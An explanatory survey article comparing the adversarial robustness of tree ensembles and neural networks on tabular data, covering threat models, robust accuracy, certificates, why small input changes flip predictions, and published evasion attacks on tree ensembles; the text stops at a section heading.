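# Adversarial robustness of tree ensembles and neural networks: why robust training methods transfer poorly between them

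## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers have studied it mainly in neural networks, especially image classifiers. But banks and hospitals make many of their predictions from tables, with one row per patient, loan applicant or payment and one column per feature. Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees, have long been the usual tool for such data. Small changes can fool these models too. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of a fraud detector that might accept a fraudulent payment once the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros. Training methods that make neural networks harder to fool transfer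 poorly to tree ensembles, partly because the two kinds of model compute their answers differently and are fitted to data by different algorithms.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test, or split, compares one feature with a fixed threshold. For example, a split might test whether a payment is above 500 euros. The answer determines which branch the input follows, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) defines a tree's prediction as the value at that leaf, the ensemble's score as the sum of its trees' predictions, and the predicted class by the sign of that score.

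The smallest possible tree is a decision stump, which has a single split. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

f(x) = w_l + w_r·1[x_j ≥ b],

where x_j is the j-th feature, b is the threshold, and 1[x_j ≥ b] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input below the threshold gets w_l, and any other input gets w_l + w_r. With w_l = −1, w_r = 2 and b = 0.5, the output is −1 at x_j = 0.49 and +1 at x_j = 0.50. There is no slope between the two values, only a jump. A deeper tree does the same thing on a larger scale. It cuts the space of inputs into boxes and gives every point in a box the same output.

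Finding the best tree for a training set is NP-complete, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every dataset. Standard algorithms therefore work greedily. At the root, the algorithm tries each feature with many thresholds, scores every candidate split by how well it separates the classes, and keeps the best one. It then repeats the search on each of the two resulting groups. It does not revise an earlier split, even if a later one shows it to be a poor choice.

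A random forest grows many such trees independently. Each tree sees a random resample of the training rows, each split can choose only from a random subset of the features, and the forest averages the results. Gradient boosting, in contrast, builds its trees in sequence. The model is a sum, F(x) = Σ f_t(x), and once T trees are in place the algorithm fits tree T+1 to whatever the current sum still gets wrong. The exponential loss shows how this works. With labels y of −1 or +1, the loss after adding a new tree is

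exp(−y(F(x) + f_{T+1}(x))) = exp(−yF(x)) · exp(−y f_{T+1}(x)).

The first factor does not depend on the new tree, so it acts as a weight on the training point. A point that the ensemble classifies correctly with a score of 2 has a weight of about 0.14, while a point that it gets wrong by the same amount has a weight of about 7.4, so the new tree is in effect fitted to the mistakes. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known boosting packages.

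Despite the name, a finished gradient-boosted model has no useful slope with respect to its input, because its output is flat inside every box. The "gradient" is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output score, which the algorithm uses to determine what the next tree should predict.

### Neural networks

A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and replaces every negative result with zero (the "rectified linear unit" that gives the network its name). The last layer skips the replacement and outputs the class scores. The network is therefore a continuous function made of linear pieces, so its output can change steeply but does not jump.

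Fitting starts from random weights. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss and its derivative with respect to every weight in the network, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. In one experiment in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of the kind just described) for 100,000 steps with 1,024 rows each. Each step revises the same set of weights, whereas ordinary boosting leaves the first tree unchanged once it has moved on to the second.

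A tabular foundation model is a recent kind of network that its developers train in advance on many tables. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model takes a labelled table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without any training on that task.

### Accuracy without an attacker

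Clinical risk prediction, credit scoring and predictive maintenance all rely on tabular data. Gradient-boosted trees were the default for such data for decades, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. That default no longer holds everywhere. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that the best neural networks, after tuning and ensembling, equalled or beat boosted trees, while foundation models led on small datasets. *Beyond IID* (June 2026), a broader benchmark of 142 datasets, found that foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned trees and conventional networks stayed ahead on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from, say, a hospital that is absent from the training set. This second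 finding runs against the commercial interest of several of the benchmark's authors, who work at Prior Labs. The company's next release, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), ranked first overall on both benchmarks by the company's own figures, although tuned networks kept the highest scores on grouped, temporal and large data. The newest evidence on very large tables is from Rubachev and colleagues, who found on eight datasets with up to about ten million rows that boosted trees and conventional networks improve in broadly similar ways as data grows. Accuracy alone therefore gives no general reason to prefer one family, and none of these benchmarks tests models against an attacker.

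### Attackers, budgets and norms

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. For an input x with true label y, it is an input x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the model's prediction at x′ differs from y. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually scale every feature from 0 to 1 beforehand, so that a change of 0.1 means a tenth of the feature's range, whether it is an age or an account balance.

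Describing an attacker requires a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed, and not just a budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues on scientific grounds that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could replace the whole input. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full access to the model and its training data, from black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters. A black-box attacker can query the target, or can attack a surrogate model and hope that the same adversarial example works on the target.

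The threat model also needs a measure of the size of a change. Four norms are common, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe the kind of change each favours. The table shows the value of each norm for a change δ that raises the first of three features by 0.3, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.4.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4) | Changes it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
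| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | few features, each by any amount |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | few features, with a limit on the total |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | small changes over more features |
| L∞ | largest change to any one feature | 0.4 | small changes spread evenly over all features |

Under the L∞ norm, an attacker may move every feature independently by up to ε, and so can cross any tree threshold that is closer than ε to the feature's current value. Under L1 or L2, moving one feature across a threshold leaves less room to move the others. A model that is robust under one norm can therefore do badly under another, and comparing two models only makes sense if both face the same norm and the same ε. Norms also measure only the size of a change. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed"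 has an L0 size of only 1, yet a lender would be right to treat the two applications differently.

### From one input to a test set

For a single input, the natural measure is the minimal distortion, the smallest change that flips the model's answer. Andriushchenko and Hein state it as an optimisation problem for labels of −1 and +1:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0,

with the extra condition that the changed input stays within the permitted range of every feature. Take the stump from earlier, with its threshold at 0.5. An input at 0.48 with true label −1 has a minimal distortion of 0.02. An input that the model already gets wrong satisfies the condition with no change at all, so its minimal distortion is zero.

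Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, or equivalently, the share whose minimal distortion is greater than ε. It falls as ε grows, and a single published figure gives its value at only one ε. For example, if five test inputs have minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, ordinary accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is 40%, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is 20%.

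The definition does not depend on what the attacker knows. An input counts as a failure if a harmful change exists, whether or not any real attacker would find it. Usage varies, however. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for instance, use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly. That figure depends on which attacks someone tried, so "empirical robustness" is a clearer name for it.

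Training for robustness means building the worst allowed change into the objective. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses on the training points. The robust version is

min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x_i + δ; θ), y_i).

For each training point, the inner maximisation in the formula finds the allowed change that makes the loss L largest. The outer minimisation finds the model parameters θ that make the sum of these worst-case losses smallest. In a network, θ is the weights, and in a tree ensemble it is the split features, thresholds and leaf values. The rest of the formula is the same for both families, so they share the same goal. Adversarial training, the standard defence for networks, approximately solves the inner problem at each update.

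The objective and the measurement are closely related. Many losses fall steadily as the margin y·f(x) rises, the margin being positive when the answer is correct. For such a loss, the largest loss occurs where the margin is smallest:

max over δ of L(y·f(x + δ)) = L(min over δ of y·f(x + δ)).

If that smallest margin, G, is above zero, no allowed change can flip the answer, and the input counts towards robust accuracy. Otherwise, it does not count. Robust training and robustness testing are both based on G.

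### Why attacks and certificates give different numbers

Computing G exactly is NP-hard for both neural networks and general tree ensembles. Exact solvers exist for both but do not scale to large models, so evaluators usually have to settle for bounds.

An attack tries particular changes and records the margin at each. Every margin it finds is at least as large as G, the smallest margin over all allowed changes. If the attack finds a margin of zero or below, it has produced an adversarial example, and the input is not robust. If it fails, the input may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that works. A certificate computes a number guaranteed to be no larger than G, so a positive result proves that no allowed change works, while a result of zero or below is inconclusive. Certificates from randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority answer over many noisy copies of the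 input, have a small probability of error.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 test inputs. An attack breaks 30 of the 80, and a certificate proves 40 of the remaining 50 robust. Empirical robustness is then 50% and certified robustness is 40%, so robust accuracy lies between the two. The other ten inputs survived the attack but have no proof of robustness. A stronger attack might break four of them and lower the upper bound to 46%, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for attacks in general. A tighter certificate might raise the lower bound. Some papers report errors instead of correct answers, in which case the attack gives the lower bound on robust test error, here 50%, and the certificate gives the upper bound, here 60%.

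Comparing the two figures can also reveal errors. If the certified figure is higher than the empirical one on the same inputs and budget, something is wrong with the certificate or the test. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both figures for its networks, using a strong standard set of attacks called AutoAttack for the empirical one, and the empirical figure is higher at every budget.

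Comparing one model family's empirical robustness with another's certified robustness can be misleading. If a network scores 50% against an attack and a tree ensemble has a certificate for 40%, the network is not necessarily more robust, because its figure is an upper bound and the ensemble's is a lower bound. The upper bound from a gradient-based attack can also be far too high when a model's output is flat almost everywhere, because the gradient then gives the attack no direction to move in. If such a model has 80% accuracy, the attack might break nothing and give an empirical robustness of 80%, even if a harmful change existed for every input. Andriushchenko and Hein warn of this effect, known as gradient masking, in networks, where attacks that need no gradients often succeed after gradient-based ones have failed.

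## Why do small changes flip ordinary trees and ordinary networks?

A tree ensemble is easier to fool when its thresholds lie closer to the data and when an attacker can cross more of them at once. The effects of many small input changes can add up similarly in a network, although it has no thresholds to cross.

### Where ordinary training puts the thresholds

A common score for candidate splits is the Gini impurity, which for two classes equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class in a group. A pure group scores 0 and an even mixture scores 0.5. The algorithm averages the impurity of the two groups that a split creates, weighted by their sizes, and chooses the split with the lowest average. Boosting packages use scores based on the loss instead. Both kinds of score depend only on which points fall on each side of the threshold, not on how far the points lie from it.

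Suppose a training set has 50 points of each class and two features. On feature A, the negative points lie between 0.46 and 0.48, and the positive points lie between 0.52 and 0.54. A threshold at 0.50 sorts every point correctly, so its impurity is 0. On feature B, every point is at least 0.2 away from a threshold at 0.50, but one point of each class is on the wrong side, which gives an impurity of about 0.04. The algorithm picks feature A. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can then flip the predictions for all 100 points, whereas a split on feature B would keep 98 of them correct.

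Ordinary boosting sometimes places the decision boundary closer to the training points than training accuracy requires. Andriushchenko and Hein plot ordinary boosted stumps and trees next to versions trained for robustness. Both versions classify every training point correctly, but the ordinary models have a very small geometric margin, which is the distance from the training points to the decision boundary. Boosting optimizes the margin of the score, y·F(x), which can be large even for a point only 0.001 away from the boundary. Robust splitting takes the geometric margin into account by scoring each candidate split after the attacker has moved the points.

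The plots show that narrow margins can be avoidable, but not how often they are. Where the classes overlap, any accurate model needs a boundary close to some of the data. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for flips within a budget of 0.004 around 2,200 test points from the ijcnn1 benchmark dataset, and found 396 for an ordinary boosted model. In 133 cases, training points of both classes lay within the same small distance, so a flip was expected. In 217 cases, all the training points within that distance belonged to one class, so the data gave no reason for a boundary there. The other 46 cases had too few training points nearby to tell. These proportions varied widely across the other datasets, so neither overlapping classes nor poorly placed thresholds can explain every flip.

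### How small effects add up in an ensemble

Crossing one threshold is often not enough to flip an ensemble. Take 30 stumps, each testing a different feature and adding +1 or −1 to the score. On some input, 20 stumps vote for the right class and 10 vote against it, so the margin is 10. Moving a supporting feature across its threshold flips that stump's vote and lowers the margin by 2. If six of the supporting features are close to their thresholds, an attacker can move all six across, which changes the vote to 14 against 16 and the margin to −2.

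The cost of this attack depends on the norm. If each of the six thresholds is 0.01 away, the attack has an L1 size of 0.06 and an L0 size of 6. Its L∞ size is only 0.01, the same as for a single crossing, so under that norm every additional nearby threshold is free. Andriushchenko and Hein express this as an equation for ensembles of stumps:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ) = Σ_k min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of y·F_k(x_k + δ_k),

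where F_k is the sum of all the stumps that test feature k. The worst case for the ensemble is simply the total of the worst cases for the separate features.

Deeper trees complicate the sum, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, describe an input by its output configuration, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Some configurations are impossible, since no input can have the same feature below 3 in one tree and above 4 in another, but the possible ones still soon outnumber the training examples. On a housing dataset with eight features and about 20,600 rows, a boosted ensemble of six trees, each at most five levels deep, had 62,248 possible configurations. With eight trees, it had 385,214. Most of these configurations never occur in training, so the sums of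 their leaf values were never checked against a known answer.

Devos and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples exploit these unusual combinations. They changed each correctly classified test input in two ways, once adversarially and once at random, with the random change altering the same number of features and having the same L∞ size. The adversarial changes sent inputs to different leaves in far more trees. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a change cannot flip the answer without altering some leaves. The experiment illustrates how the damage spreads through an ensemble, but it does not prove that unusual combinations are the cause. The difference was smaller on datasets with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

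An ensemble can be very confident in a wrong answer a short distance past the decision boundary. Devos and colleagues measured uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class, so 0 means certainty and 1 means an even chance. On a speech dataset called phoneme, average uncertainty was 0.017 for normal inputs and 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples. When the attacker could make changes five times as large as the median minimal distortion, it fell to 0.008, so the model was slightly more certain of its wrong answers than of its predictions on normal inputs.

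### How small effects add up in a network

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the score changes by

f(x + δ) − f(x) = Σ_j w_j·δ_j,

where w_j is the slope of the score with respect to input j. Under an L∞ budget, the most damaging change moves every input by the full ε, in whichever direction hurts the correct class. The score then moves by ε·Σ_j |w_j|. For a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, there are 784 inputs. If every slope has a size of 0.1 and ε is 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.001, but together they move the score by 0.784. A correct answer with a margin of 0.5 would flip.

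Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical change in the score is 0.001 × √784, or 0.028. The attack changes the score 28 times as much without moving any pixel further. In this example, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. A network with many inputs can therefore be stable under noise but easy to attack.

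The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, but for a network it holds only while the change stays within one linear piece. Beyond that piece the slopes can change, so the true effect may be larger or smaller than calculated.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

Another account of adversarial examples puts more weight on the data than on how models add up evidence. In this account, some patterns, called non-robust features, help predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse them. Training only for accuracy encourages a model to use these features. For example, feature A in the earlier example separates the classes perfectly, so the tree that uses it classifies every point correctly, but an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can reverse the feature for every point.

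This account applies to both trees and networks, but removing a non-robust feature may reduce accuracy because the model has to rely on something else. In the example, switching from A to B reduces training accuracy from 100% to 98%. Moving a badly placed threshold, by contrast, can improve robustness without reducing accuracy, as in Andriushchenko and Hein's plots. The two accounts are compatible. A network can add up hundreds of weak non-robust features, and an ensemble can do the same with its splits.

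The two families respond differently as the size of the change varies. The table uses the examples above and assumes that all six of the ensemble's nearby thresholds are exactly 0.01 away, that no others are within 0.02, and that the network stays within one linear piece.

| Largest change to any input | Change in the network's score | Votes in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.392 | 20 to 10 |
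| 0.010 | 0.784 | 14 to 16 |
| 0.020 | 1.568 | 14 to 16 |

Halving the change halves its effect on the network. In the ensemble, a change of 0.005 has no effect, and a change of 0.01 has the full effect. Researchers usually describe this difference with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the example network's slopes are the same everywhere, its L is 78.4 under the L∞ norm, so an input with a margin of 0.5 is safe against any change smaller than 0.5/78.4, or about 0.006. A tree ensemble has no finite Lipschitz constant because its output can jump over an arbitrarily short distance, so its margin alone does not indicate how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

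The lack of slopes also affects defences. Devos and colleagues note that methods that use the decision boundary near an input to detect adversarial examples work poorly on tree ensembles, because it is hard to extract information from the area around a point on a step function.

### Depth, number of trees, and forests against boosting

The number of thresholds a tree can contain grows quickly with depth, from seven with three levels of splits to 511 with nine. If having more thresholds makes one more likely to lie close to a given input, deeper trees should be easier to fool.

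Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) provide some evidence for this in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They trained ordinary random forests with depths from 3 to 9 and between 5 and 125 trees. For each forest, they searched for the L∞ budget at which an attacker could flip about 10% of the correct answers. On three datasets, covering income, credit and payment fraud, this budget appeared to shrink as tree depth increased. Ionosphere, which has only 351 rows, showed no clear pattern. They suggest that small trees may already learn enough from a dataset of this size, so further splits add little.

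Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect. The voting example suggests that this is because similar trees widen the margin but also add votes that an attacker can flip. With 60 stumps instead of 30, the vote might start at 40 to 20, with 12 supporting features near their thresholds. Crossing all 12 makes it 28 to 32, so the same budget still flips the answer. This experiment covered only forests, and the result may not hold for boosted trees, which correct one another's errors.

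Devos and colleagues compared a random forest with an XGBoost model on each of eight datasets, giving both models the same number of trees and the same maximum depth. They computed the minimal distortion for correctly classified test inputs. The table gives the median under the L∞ norm, along with each model's ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | XGBoost accuracy | Forest accuracy | XGBoost median distortion | Forest median distortion |
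|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 88% | 86% | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| spambase | 95% | 92% | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |
| covtype | 89% | 76% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| higgs | 85% | 83% | 0.0051 | 0.012 |
| ijcnn1 | 99% | 93% | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, 2 against 4 | 99% | 98% | 0.032 | 0.0098 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 against 4 | 87% | 84% | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| webspam | 99% | 93% | 0.0014 | 0.0041 |

Flipping the forests' predictions took larger changes on seven of the eight datasets, but the forests were less accurate on all eight. On covtype, where the forest's advantage in distortion was largest, it was 13 percentage points less accurate. Its predictions may have been harder to flip partly because it had not learned the finer distinctions in the data. Comparing the models at equal depth may not be fair either, since forests often use deeper trees than boosting does.

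Gerlach and colleagues tuned each method separately for both accuracy and robust accuracy, which avoids the problem of equal depth. Their forests had higher robust accuracy than boosted trees on five of six datasets, but most of that lead disappears after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. On Ionosphere, for example, attacks lowered the forest's accuracy from 92% to 83% and the boosted trees' from 85% to 80%, so the boosted trees kept a larger share of their correct answers. The same was true on three other datasets. The forest kept a clearly larger share only on the fraud data, where its accuracy fell from 77% to 10% and the boosted trees' fell from 76% to 3%. That result is hard to interpret because the paper's text describes the boosted trees as more robust on this dataset, which contradicts its table.

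Forests may well have an advantage at equal size, but these two studies do not show that it remains after tuning. Neither study includes neural networks, but the 2016 benchmark by Kantchelian and colleagues tested several types of model, including neural networks.

### Glitches

Some jumps are reasonable. If a university admits every applicant above a certain grade, two applicants with nearly identical grades can get different answers. Chandra and colleagues are interested in a stranger pattern, in which a model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They call this a glitch. Formally, it consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature, with x in the middle. The output must either fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, and it must satisfy

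min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

α sets how abrupt the reversal must be to count as a glitch. A single stump cannot have a glitch because its output jumps only once, although small changes can still flip its prediction for inputs near the threshold. An ensemble can have one wherever two thresholds on the same feature are close together and move the score in opposite directions.

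One boosted model predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant partly from the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries, where higher values usually indicate higher risk. When Chandra and colleagues raised this value from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the model's output fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, no patient could have this record. The search was free to choose the other features, and it set the standard error of the cell radius to −0.6, although a standard error cannot be negative.

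Glitches are common when the search covers the whole input space. Chandra and colleagues found them in at least one feature of each of the 15 models they examined, including 12 of the 22 features in the ordinary ijcnn1 model. They set α to 0.001, which is low enough to include mild reversals. Glitches were much rarer near real data. The search around the 2,200 ijcnn1 test points found 31, compared with the 396 flips described earlier. Robust training did not reliably remove them. The robust ijcnn1 model had 34 near its test points, and on a diabetes dataset the robust model had 23 and the ordinary one 15. But on webspam the robust model had none and the ordinary one had 72.

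Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where training data is scarce, but they have not tested this. They also prove that deciding whether an ensemble contains a glitch of a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth four. In a model with a finite Lipschitz constant L, no glitch can have an α above L/2, so networks can oscillate too, but their slopes limit how sharply.

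### Sensitivity to chosen features

Robust accuracy describes what can happen near particular test inputs, while sensitivity describes whether changing only certain features, such as age or sex, can produce a large change in the output anywhere in the input space. Earlier tools searched for a single pair of inputs that showed such a change. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many regions of the input space are affected.

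The regions are the boxes of constant output that the thresholds create. A box counts as sensitive if the output changes by more than a chosen gap when the selected features cross at most d thresholds. In the paper's small example, two trees have two thresholds on each of two features, which makes nine boxes. With d = 1 and a gap of 80, two of the nine boxes are sensitive, because they are neighbours and their outputs, −15 and 70, differ by 85.

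This measure can't replace a perturbation budget, because crossing a threshold counts as one step whether it requires a change of 0.001 or 0.4. A tiny box that no real input enters also counts as much as a large one full of data. The count is also hard to compute. Naik and colleagues' tool, which estimates it to within 10% with at least 90% confidence, finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within 30 minutes each. Its success rate fell below half for ensembles with more than about 400 thresholds.

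Naik and colleagues used the tool to study L1 regularisation, which penalises large leaf values during training. They trained 24 boosted models on the Adult income dataset with four levels of the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced the number of sensitive boxes while accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that models with similar accuracy can react very differently to small changes. However, part of the reduction may come from the measure itself, because smaller leaf values make it harder for any change to exceed a fixed gap, whether or not fewer predictions flip.

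## How do you attack a model that has no useful gradient?

The standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In a tree ensemble that gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker has to get a direction from the model's answers to many queries, the structure of the trees, or a second model that does have useful gradients. These attacks differ greatly in strength, and a weak one can make a fragile ensemble look almost perfectly robust.

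### Gradient attacks on a flat function

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, and the sign function keeps only its direction. Every feature therefore moves by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

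x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(x_t), y))).

The step size is α, and Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. PGD recomputes the slope at each new point, which helps because a network's slopes change from one linear piece to the next. Attackers usually run it from several random starting points within the budget.

For the stump with its threshold at 0.5 and an input at 0.48, the output is the same at 0.479, 0.480 and 0.481, so the slope is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged, even though a change of 0.02 would flip the answer. PGD fails in the same way at every step. With a random start, the input stays where it lands, so each restart is one random guess.

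Such guesses rarely work when the attacker has to cross several thresholds at once. In the earlier ensemble of 30 stumps, six supporting features were 0.01 from their thresholds. With a budget of 0.02, a random start has a one in four chance of crossing each threshold and a one in 4,096 chance of crossing all six.

### Learning from the model's answers

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, measures the slope instead of calculating it. The attacker changes one feature by a small width h and compares the loss before and after:

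g_j = (L(x + h·e_j) − L(x)) / h,

where e_j is a change to feature j alone. This needs the model's output probabilities but not its internals. On a network, a small h gives a good estimate of the slope. On a tree, the result depends on whether the change happens to cross a threshold. For the input at 0.48, a width of 0.001 gives an estimate of zero, while a width of 0.03 crosses the threshold and registers the jump.

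Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating slopes. It proposes a random change, keeps it if the loss rises, and tries again from there. On images, each proposal alters a square patch of pixels, which gives the attack its name. Andriushchenko and Hein had already built a similar attack for trees, called Cube, which moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the budget and keeps the move if the margin falls. Moves of this size can cross any threshold within reach. The attacker can also see partial progress in the score. In the ensemble of 30 stumps, the first crossing lowers the margin from 10 to 8 and the second lowers it to 6, so the attacker can find the crossings one at a time before the label changes.

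Some attackers see only the label, so they learn nothing from a change to the input unless it changes the label. They usually start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. HopSkipJump first uses binary search along the line between the two inputs to find the decision boundary. It then tries many tiny random moves around that point, records which ones the model still misclassifies, and averages the results to estimate a direction to move in. It then repeats the cycle.

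Cheng and colleagues search over directions instead of points. For a direction θ, their attack looks for

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the model misclassifies x + λθ/‖θ‖.

Binary search finds this distance, and the attacker then changes the direction θ to shorten it. Sign-OPT, a 2020 version, needs fewer queries to choose each change in direction. The distance to the wall of a box generally changes gradually with θ, even though the model's output changes in jumps, so label-only attacks can make progress on trees when ZOO gets no signal.

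Label-only attacks can still get stuck. Suppose the original input is at (0.9, 0.9), and one tree causes a wrong answer in two separate boxes. In the first box, both features are at most 0.2, and in the second, both are between 0.4 and 0.6. An attack that has reached (0.2, 0.2) has found a change with an L∞ size of 0.7. Every small step from there towards the original leads to a correct answer, so the attack stops without finding the second box, which a change of size 0.3 would reach.

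### Searching the leaves

An attacker with access to the trees can jump straight between such boxes. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a search over output configurations. Each configuration lists the leaf that an input reaches in every tree, and two configurations are neighbours if they differ in only one tree. If all the other trees stay in the same leaf throughout the area, the two boxes in the example are neighbours, and one move takes the attacker from 0.7 to 0.3.

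The search starts from an input that the model misclassifies. The boxes of the leaves this input reaches overlap in a region where the ensemble's output is constant, and the search finds the point in that region closest to the original input. It then tries replacing one leaf at a time. A replacement qualifies if its box overlaps those of the other trees' leaves, the ensemble's answer is still wrong, and the new region is closer to the original input. The search picks the qualifying replacement that gets closest and repeats the process until no replacement qualifies.

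Each step takes little computation for two reasons. First, replacing a leaf changes the score by the difference between two leaf values, so the search doesn't need to run the whole model again. Second, Zhang and colleagues prove that only trees whose thresholds touch the current closest point can offer an improvement. On MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features, the search against a 400-tree model considered about 368 neighbours per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Each step took about as much computation as one query to the full model, whereas HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT needed at least 100 queries per step.

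A simpler search that changed one feature at a time got stuck early, with an average L2 distortion of 0.229 on MNIST, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-based search. Another simpler search considered every leaf of every tree and reached 0.081, but took about 23 times as long as the leaf-based search.

To see how far each attack was from the true minimum distortion, Zhang and colleagues ran an exact method based on integer programming. The table gives the average L∞ distortion that each attack found on ordinary boosted trees, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. Smaller numbers mean a stronger attack.

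| Dataset | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Leaf-based search | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| covtype | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| HIGGS | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| MNIST | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

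On ijcnn1, which has 22 features, all the attacks found changes fairly close to the minimum needed to fool the model. On the two image datasets, the label-only attacks found changes 5 to 14 times larger than necessary. Someone who tested the MNIST model only with HopSkipJump would conclude that fooling it takes an average change of 0.117, when 0.014 is enough. The leaf-based search can also overstate robustness, since the changes it found on these datasets were about twice the minimum. It came closer on random forests, where its L2 distortions were at most 7% above the minimum.

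On MNIST, the exact method took an average of 375 seconds per input and the leaf-based search took 0.24 seconds. On HIGGS, the averages were 52 minutes and 0.04 seconds. The leaf-based search was also faster than the label-only attacks on every dataset, but that comparison isn't entirely even. The leaf-based search needs access to the trees, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, and it began from 20 starting points while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT began from one. When Zhang and colleagues gave every attack between 1 and 40 starting points, the leaf-based search still found small changes in much less time.

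More recent work has sped up attacks on whole test sets. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that attacks on the same ensemble keep changing the same features. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two models, one trained on MNIST and one on webspam. For each model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

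Cascioli and colleagues use the first few attacks to find which features to let vary, and hold all the others fixed. This makes many branches unreachable, which leaves smaller trees to search. Any adversarial example for the smaller trees also fools the full ensemble. If the search finds none, one may still exist, so the attacker has to search the full ensemble. They applied this to the exact method and to Veritas, a faster search that builds up a compatible set of leaves tree by tree, and report an average speedup of 7.7 times and a maximum of 35. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) proposes a label-only attack for tables that mix different types of feature.

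### Five attacks on security data

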